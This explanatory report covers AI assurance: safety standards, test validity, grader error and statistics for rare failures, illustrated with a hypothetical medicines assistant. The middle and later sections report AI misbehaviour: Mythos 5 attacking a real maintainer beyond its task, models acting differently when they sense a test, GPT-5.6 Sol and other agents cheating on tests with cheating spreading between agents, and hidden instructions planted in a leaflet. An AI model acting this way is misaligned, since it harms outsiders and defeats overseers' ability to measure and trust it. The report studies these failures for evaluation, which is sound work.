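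TechNet also proposed a library of mathematically defined metrics and a common scale for the severity of failures, modelled on the one security specialists use for software vulnerabilities. Common definitions would help people compare products, because two companies could currently each report one dangerous answer per million and mean different things by "dangerous". However, a fixed library could also encourage teams to report whatever metrics it contains. A "dose accuracy" metric, for example, might count a harmless rounding error and a fatal overdose equally.

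NIST's progress has been slow compared with the technology. At the end of July 2026, almost a year after comments closed, NIST still listed only the outline for TEVV, although it had published a full draft on documentation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST set up a task group in May to work on the TEVV text. The Alliance also expects regulators to eventually cite the work of NIST's consortium, which would give companies a reason to follow it before it becomes a standard.

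### A claims-based process for US defence

The US Department of Defense wants to adopt AI quickly, but failures in the systems it buys can kill people. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process that starts from an assurance case and works back to the tests. The main claim for every system is that, while operating within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its life cycle. This is broader than a safety claim, because a harmless system that fails at its mission wouldn't satisfy it.

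The process has three phases. To prepare for assurance, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, decide what evidence each needs and who will review it, and record all this in an assurance plan. To establish assurance, they repeatedly assess the system, fix what they find and check the fixes, until the relevant people accept the assurance case. To maintain assurance, they monitor the system in use, control changes to it and reassess it regularly, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. They must have a plan for this last phase before the system enters service.

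Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument to combine reviews that different offices now conduct separately. In their example, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a specially designed pattern, so the robot passes both reviews with that weakness. Separate reviews also waste time, since developers may have to repeat a test or rewrite a report for each office.

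The medicines assistant's operator could have the same problem with its own departments. Its security team might protect the database from intruders while its pharmacists check the entries. Both might miss that a drug company can influence replies by hiding instructions to the model in a leaflet that staff copy into the database. A shared claim, such as "only the operator's instructions affect which drug the assistant recommends", would make somebody responsible for checking this.

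The framework sets no performance level or risk limit, and each programme chooses its own test methods and assigns its own roles. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. The choice of stakeholders is therefore very important, because those under pressure to meet a delivery date may accept a weak case, and the system would still count as "assured". Kapusta and colleagues expect clear requirements and approval points to speed up development, but they describe no trial of the process and say that practical use will need more detail.

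TEVV-Athlon and the defence process fit together fairly well. A team could use the defence process to decide which claims need evidence and then design a TEVV-Athlon to collect that evidence.

### Standards for vehicles, aircraft and AI in general

A team that sells to carmakers or airlines has less freedom, because these industries have their own documents for machine learning components. Some of these documents set rules for the development process, and others require a safety argument.

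UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for such a vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says this approach differs from that of a traditional UL safety standard. The company must write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning, but UL 4600 sets no pass mark for road tests. The third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks and is still the most recent. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer product safety regulator, lists a meeting of the UL 4600 committee scheduled for April 2026.

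ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles, including cars with a human driver. Carmakers use it alongside ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A pedestrian detector that has no fault but can't recognise someone carrying a ladder would come under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release and, like the AMLAS method, requires an assurance argument to connect them.

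Aviation authorities have usually relied on a controlled development process, in which each line of code traces back to a requirement. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper, which is guidance rather than regulation, on machine learning systems that assist people or work with them. The paper replaces much of that tracing with objectives for data, training and verification, and applicants show how they met each one. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, formed a joint group in 2019 to produce a development standard for aircraft products that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

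The general ISO and IEC documents require less. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) describes the difficulties of testing AI systems and techniques that testers can use, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) contains requirements, but they concern how an organisation manages its AI work. NIST modelled the structure of its outline partly on this standard.

| Document | Does it prescribe steps? | Does it demand an argument? | Does it set numbers? |
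|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | It lists topics to cover and leaves the methods open | Yes | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It sets out a life cycle for AI in vehicles | Yes | No; the manufacturer sets its own targets |
| EASA's concept paper | It has objectives for each part of development | No; applicants show that they met each objective | No; failure limits come from existing aircraft rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Its subject is the development process | No; it relies on following the process | No; failure limits come from existing aircraft rules |
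| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | No; it describes techniques | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It requires management processes | No | No |

None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for learned models. A general limit would make little sense, because the same error rate may be harmless in one product and deadly in another. The assistant's limit of one dangerous answer in a million therefore has to come from its operator's risk analysis. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't help show that the assistant meets this limit. It would be evidence that the supplier has processes for managing its AI work, but the model could still confuse two drugs.

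### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

A prescriptive standard specifies what a team must do, for example "test the assistant with at least 10,000 questions, including 1,000 about children". A goal-based standard specifies what the team must show, for example "the assistant gives safe advice about children", and lets the team choose how to show it.

Prescriptive rules are easier to audit. An auditor can count the questions without knowing much about medicine, and two auditors will usually reach the same answer. Competing companies also know they face the same demands. A small company may prefer a clear list to the cost of working out and defending its own argument.

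However, the people who write the list can only include the problems they know about. A rule about 10,000 questions made some sense when people typed a question and read the answer. Following it would reveal little about a version of the assistant that can reorder prescriptions, because the dangerous step might come after 20 harmless ones. Under a goal-based standard, the operator would have to show that this version was safe too, and could choose tests that follow the whole sequence. This is the main reason goal-based standards fit new technology better. They also let a team use a better method as soon as somebody invents it.

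However, a goal-based standard needs expert reviewers, who have to decide whether the evidence supports "safe advice about children" and may disagree with one another. There may not be enough people who understand both machine learning and the industry concerned. Because the standard leaves the choice of method open, a company can also choose whichever method makes its product look best, and an inexperienced reviewer may not notice.

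Either kind can turn into form-filling. Under a prescriptive standard, an operator could ask 10,000 questions so simple that any model would pass. The Nimrod's manufacturer was writing a safety case, where the goal was to show that the aircraft was safe, but it still produced what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". Marks expects pressure to standardise TEVV-Athlon as well, since auditors want evidence and executives want results they can understand. An organisation could easily turn the four stages into a form that staff could complete without learning anything about the system.

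A team doesn't have to choose one kind for everything. The medicines assistant's operator could use a goal-based plan for the hazards and fixed rules for routine checks that should be the same each time. One rule could require the daily check of the model's version number. Another could require the operator to rerun the same set of questions after every update and hold the new version back if it gave a dangerous answer that the old one had avoided. An auditor could check both rules in an afternoon. The pharmacists' two weeks should stay open-ended, because their job is to find problems that aren't on anybody's list, and a script would limit them to what its author had already thought of. The operator can still require them to record what they tried and what happened.

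## Checking that a test measures what the claim is about

Even if the medicines assistant passes every test in its operator's plan, the assurance case still has to justify inferring from those results how the assistant will behave when the public uses it. A test is valid for a claim to the extent that this inference is sound, so validity depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a pharmacy exam may be a valid test of what a model knows about drugs but a poor test of whether it notices that a user is pregnant.

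Test writers often neglect to check that a test measures what the claim is about. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. Without a definition of harmlessness, nobody can check whether a benchmark's questions measure it. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

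### Coverage and consistency

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this effect on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

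The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right with four tries at each question, which takes 16 right answers. The five models averaged 86% on this measure. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A single wrong answer in six lowers this chance to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

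How far the score falls depends on whether the errors are spread out or concentrated in a few questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got about 70% of the families entirely right (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It got 92.4%, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it answered wrongly nearly every time. Testers will find an error like that as soon as they ask the right question, but they can easily miss one that appears once in six tries. Averaged over all the models, consistent errors and occasional errors each caused about half of the shortfall.

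Small changes of wording or layout can also change whether a model answers correctly. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts at the other three. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that models can do this kind of task.

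Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and the medicines assistant doesn't read images. But in 8% of wrong answers the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Mentioning kidney disease halfway through an ordinary question about ibuprofen changes the problem in much the same way.

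The operator can ask each question several times, write variants that change one detail, and report how many sets of a question and its variants produced no dangerous answers. Repeats can't replace new questions, because asking about one drug a thousand times doesn't show how the system answers questions about other drugs.

Repeating a question is also a slow way to find behaviour that a model shows very rarely. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, instead search the runs an agent could produce. Their program branches into several possible continuations, concentrates on the branches that look most likely to become unsafe, and drops any that are too improbable. It then calculates a safety score, which is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe runs. On 72 tasks with four older open models, the search found unsafe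 runs that ordinary testing had missed. However, the method needs the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and a company that buys access to a commercial model may not get these probabilities.

### Resemblance to real work

A model can do well on short questions with known answers but badly at a real job. Kelly and colleagues cite benchmarks and reports of real use in which frontier models often failed to complete multi-step tasks, such as research engineering.

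Suppose the medicines assistant's operator has to choose between two models with the same score on a pharmacy exam. Each exam item contains one question, but users often put two or three in a single message. When a user asks about both a dose and alcohol, one model answers both questions, while the other answers only the one about the dose. The exam can't reveal this difference, so the operator has to test both models on messages from its own users.

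A simple check is to mix 100 test questions with 100 real ones and ask a pharmacist to identify which are real. If she does much better than chance, the operator can use her reasons to revise the test questions. She might have noticed, for example, that every test question names the drug, or that none mentions a second medicine. Before release, the operator could get real questions from a pharmacy's telephone line, with permission. Once an early version is in use, users' conversations with it are a better source.

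### The set-up of the test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. The software company MindStudio reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, has cautioned that such a score doesn't prove general intelligence.

MindStudio thinks the adapter can be fair if the product people buy also preserves the model's reasoning between steps. It objects to OpenAI comparing the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. On this view, the 99.9% result is relevant to a claim about a product that keeps the model's reasoning, but a company whose product discards that reasoning needs a result obtained without the adapter.

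Reasoning effort, or how much a model reasons before it answers, also affects results. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 68% of the families entirely right at its highest effort setting and 35% at a low one. Extra reasoning costs money, so an operator might be tempted to test at the highest setting and sell the product at a lower one.

Testers sometimes have good reason to use different settings from the product's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. This suits a claim about a model's abilities, but a claim about how often the finished product causes harm needs a test with the filters on.

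For every test, the medicines assistant's operator should record the model version, instructions, reasoning effort, tools and filters, then compare them with the live product's settings. If the operator later lowers the reasoning effort to save money, it needs to run the tests again.

### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model how it would behave is easier than watching it, but the answers can be misleading. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

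In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation at AISI. They added increasing amounts of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either asked the model about the attack or let it carry on working. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. After 16, it gave that answer even more often, but it kept attacking in every run when allowed to carry on working. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

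Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded, because only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training in good behaviour carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

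A model's answers about ethics or safety are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task. The medicines assistant, though much simpler than a hacking agent, could have the same fault. If someone asks whether pregnant women can take a certain drug, it may correctly refer them to a pharmacist. It might still state a dose to a user who mentioned her pregnancy three messages earlier and is now asking about her headache. To find out, testers have to write that whole conversation and see what the assistant does.

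### Evaluation awareness

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked in the recreated incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that it might be in a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for validity if the model then behaves differently than it would in use.

Researchers who test alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended, use some narrower terms. OpenAI uses "alignment evaluation awareness" to discuss whether a model acts "more aligned because it knows it's in an alignment evaluation". It treats this as one kind of metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also distinguish simulation awareness, the recognition that the surroundings are artificial.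 A model that recognises a simulation may take harmful actions it would avoid in real life, whereas one that recognises an alignment test may avoid harmful actions it would otherwise take.

To measure a model's awareness of being tested, researchers usually read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. In a second AISI experiment, with 100 simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, but identified the task as one 45% of the time when asked. Asking may have suggested the idea to the model, and the model may also have suspected a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

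A fall in how often models mention being tested is equally hard to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo warned that this was not clearly an improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model may be worse at recognising tests, but that there are more worrying explanations, including that it still recognises them but no longer says so.

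To find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary what the model is told about the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its score substantially, in opposite directions.

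For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. The evidence that a model's idea of a test's purpose can change the result is some of the best so far. The comparison with real use is less certain, because it depends on the real decisions being about as hard as the test ones. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that agents behave better in use than in tests.

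AISI's 100 challenges suggest the error could also go the other way. Mythos 5 attempted an attack outside its task in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised the alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

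GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but this result is harder to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also think this in real use. For example, Mythos 5 attacked a real target that it had called simulated.

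Good behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. By itself, that reasoning would mean no model could pass, because finding few faults would be as alarming as finding many. METR avoids this problem by looking for evidence beyond the test, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

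The operator of the medicines assistant doesn't have that access, but it can copy the OpenAI experiment on a small scale. It could run the same questions three times, once as users would send them, once with a note that this is a safety test, and once with a note that this is a friendliness test. If the number of dangerous answers changes, the ordinary test results may also depend on cues about the test's purpose. The operator can't correct for this by adjusting the score, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. It needs test questions that look more like ordinary use, and a comparison with real conversations as soon as it has some.

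### Mistakes by the grader

A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. It can miss a dangerous answer, or raise a false alarm about a safe one. To estimate how often each happens, the operator can have people label a set of answers without seeing the grader's decisions, then compare. Suppose pharmacists label 400 of the assistant's answers, with these invented results:

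| | Pharmacists: dangerous | Pharmacists: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the answer | 90 | 3 |
| Grader passes the answer | 10 | 297 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 3 out of 300, or 1%. The operator can use these to correct a test result:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader flags 2.78% of answers, the true rate is about (0.0278 − 0.01)/0.89, or 2%. This correction is useless for checking a limit of one in a million. If ten of 10 million answers were dangerous, the grader would flag about nine of them, along with roughly 100,000 safe answers. A grader with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% or 2% could also easily produce three false alarms in 300, and that uncertainty is thousands of times larger than the rate the operator wants to measure.

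Pharmacists could read every flagged answer, but at a minute each this would take almost 1,700 hours. They still wouldn't see the answer the grader missed, and misses also increase the number of test questions the operator needs. A program that compares doses with the database should raise far fewer false alarms than a model reading for anything dangerous, so the operator should use such a program wherever it can.

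A grader's miss rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare. The assistant produces so few dangerous answers that the pharmacists would have to write most of the 100 themselves. A grader might catch every tenfold overdose they invented and still overlook a reply that turns "four times a day" into "every four hours". The labelled examples should therefore include real mistakes from earlier versions, and two pharmacists should label each one independently, because either could miss an error.

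Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers to Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed examples of the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of all such answers might be correct or defensible. This is useful evidence of how often the grader rejects correct answers, but not of how often it accepts wrong ones, because the review covered only rejected answers. Checking one model with another is also weaker than checking it against people, since both models may make the same mistakes. Models tend to prefer their own output, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

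Even a careful grader will give wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions. The review found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that answered all 99 questions correctly would score about 84%. The medicines assistant's answer key is the drug database, so pharmacists need to check a sample of the database's entries against the manufacturers' current advice.

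Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a software task the model can complete, measured in human working time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of the figures reliable. Defining cheating and its penalty in advance would at least stop testers from choosing the figure they like best.

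### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask these questions about any test result in an assurance case:

- Where does the case explain why this result supports this claim, and what would make that explanation false?
- How many times did the testers ask each question, and what happened when they changed one detail?
- Could somebody who knows the users tell the test questions from real ones?
- Which settings differed from those of the product people will use?
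- Did the testers observe the behaviour, or ask the model about it?
- Does the score change when the testers tell the model that the test has a different purpose?
- What are the grader's miss and false-alarm rates, and where did the labelled failures come from?
- Who checked the answer key, and when?

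## How many tests a claim about millions of uses needs

A test can use realistic questions, the right settings and a careful grader and still be too small to support its claim. The operator of the invented medicines assistant claims that at most one answer in a million states a dangerous dose as correct, a limit its medical director has accepted. If the operator asks 10,000 good questions and gets no dangerous answers, the result is consistent with that claim. But an assistant that gave dangerous answers a hundred times as often as the limit allows would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

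### What a clean run rules out

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's answer to a randomly chosen question is dangerous. If the answers are independent, so that one failure tells us nothing about the next, the probability of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

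The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above the bound would produce a run with no failures less than one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A small test can't rule out a high failure rate, even if every run succeeds. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which is about when to let agents act without human approval, calculates that after ten clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. It adds that runs approved by a reviewer bound the failure rate only under review, whereas the operator needs to know the rate without review.

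For the medicines assistant, 10,000 clean tests give an upper bound of about three dangerous answers in 10,000. At 10 million questions a month, that allows about 3,000 dangerous answers a month. A hundred thousand clean tests would allow 300, and a million would allow 30. The operator needs about 3 million clean tests to reach the limit of ten a month that the medical director accepted.

If some answers fail, the operator can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of *p* at which the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer in *n* tests is 5%:

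Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

| Result | Tests needed to show one in a million |
|---|---|
| No dangerous answers | 3.0 million |
| One dangerous answer | 4.7 million |
| Two dangerous answers | 6.3 million |
| None flagged, by a grader that catches 80% of dangerous answers | 3.7 million |

Each failure increases the number of tests needed, even for claims that are much easier to support. To show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails in at most 5% of runs, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

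The last row of the table follows from the first. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous answers, the operator has to show that it flags at most 0.8 in a million, which takes about 3.7 million tests (3.0 million divided by 0.8). This assumes the grader also catches 80% of the mistakes the assistant actually makes. If it always misses a particular kind of mistake, running more tests will not reveal it.

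The operator also has to decide before testing starts when to stop. Suppose it plans 3.0 million tests, finds one dangerous answer, and carries on to 4.7 million. An assistant exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, and the probability that it passes would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. Some confidence bounds stay valid no matter when the testers stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one and finds that it increases the number of tests by only a small factor.

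An assistant that is safer than the claim requires can still easily fail this test. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 2 million questions, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3.0 million tests without giving one. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. The assistant's rate of dangerous answers therefore has to be about a tenth of the permitted rate before its operator can expect it to pass.

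Splitting the claim by type of failure increases the number of tests needed. The assistant's assurance case allows four dangerous answers in ten million from retrieving the wrong entry, three from misstating an entry and two from failing to refer the user to a pharmacist. Showing these limits separately would take 7.5 million, 10 million and 15 million clean tests, and confidence that all three hold could still be as low as 85%. The operator would do better to test the overall claim on complete answers and use smaller tests of each stage to find out what goes wrong. The separate claim about children's doses needs its own 3.0 million questions about children.

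Proving part of a system correct can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program whose developers have proved it correct for all inputs except a group that makes up a share *w* of ordinary use. They only have to test that group, and the number of tests needed is proportional to *w*. Suppose the medicines assistant used fixed, approved text for nine questions in ten, and its operator could prove that the text was safe for all of them. The other tenth could then have a failure rate of ten in a million, which takes only 300,000 clean tests to show. But the proof has to cover the software that decides which questions get the fixed text, so a language model couldn't make that decision.

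### Randomness in replies and in questions

A rate of one dangerous reply in a million can arise in different ways. At one extreme, every question has the same small chance of getting a dangerous reply, because the model chooses its words partly at random. At the other extreme, one question in a million gets a dangerous reply every time and all the others are safe. Asking one question over and over would eventually reveal the first problem but almost certainly not the second.

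The overall rate of dangerous replies is the sum, over all questions, of how often people ask each one multiplied by its chance of a dangerous reply. Testers therefore have to sample questions as well as replies. Making the model always choose its most likely word would remove most of the randomness in its replies, but if a question led to a dangerous reply, the model would then give that reply to everyone who asked it.

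Repeated replies are less informative than they look. Suppose the operator writes 100,000 questions and collects 30 replies to each, which makes 3 million replies. Suppose also that the correlation between replies to the same question is 0.5. For rare failures, this means that if one reply to a question is dangerous, another reply to that question has about a 50% chance of being dangerous too. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

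*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *N* is the total number of replies, *m* the number of replies per question and *r* the correlation. Here that is 3,000,000/15.5, or about 194,000. If all 3 million replies are safe, the bound is about 15 in a million rather than one in a million, and it allows about 155 dangerous answers a month. Asking 3 million different questions once each would have been far better.

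The operator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because there are none to compare. The operator has to use failures from earlier versions, or assume the worst and count each question once. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled replies to about 90 safety prompts and found that models with similar scores on a conventional test could have quite different failure rates. The estimates treat each reply as independent, but Broadwater warns that this may make them look more certain than they are, since shared conditions on the supplier's computers could also affect many replies at once.

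Results on different questions can also be correlated. If a program generates 3 million questions from 2,000 sentence templates, each template accounts for 1,500 of them. Even if the correlation between results from the same template is only 0.01, the 3 million questions provide only as much information as about 188,000 independent tests. Real users also ask about a medicine in far more than 2,000 ways.

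### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pass on their failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents that stayed honest either handed in a correct program and let that test fail, or pointed out that the test was wrong. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to pass that test.

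In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network was a planted cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents kept quiet about the fault, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

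Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The team's record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one there cheated as well. The models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and on the second problem in the network experiment none of 3,055 agents cheated. But cheating can start without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical conjectures. One discovered that it could make a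 theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones.

Testing each agent alone gives the wrong rate for a claim about a team of agents. In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but in teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. The tester has to run whole teams, and one network of 256 agents may provide little more evidence of how often cheating takes hold than a single independent test. The medicines assistant doesn't work in a team, but its operator could create a similar problem by letting it reuse its past answers, because one wrong dose could then reach thousands of people.

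### The limits of testing very reliable software

Safety engineers faced these numbers long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a precise estimate.

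Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, with miles in place of questions. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance.

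Finding and fixing faults through testing brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military command system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault.

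Engineers have also tried combining several versions of a program. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and each of two language models independently gets a tenth of the hard questions wrong and no others. Each model is wrong once in 1,000 questions, but both are wrong once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if all their failures were independent. The medicines assistant's operator therefore can't justify a claimed failure rate of one in a million by having a second model check the first and multiplying their error rates.

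Both papers are mainly about failure rates far below the assistant's target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to show such extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the IEC 61508 standard also acknowledges the difficulty, although the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its most demanding integrity level. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that merely follows a standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

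Butler and Finelli allow for an exception: even very high reliability can be measured if a system receives inputs slowly but testers can run it quickly. A system that receives one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, could reach their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days of testing. The medicines assistant resembles this exception. Language models can answer many test questions at once, and 3.0 million questions is only about nine days of the assistant's normal use, so running the test is feasible.

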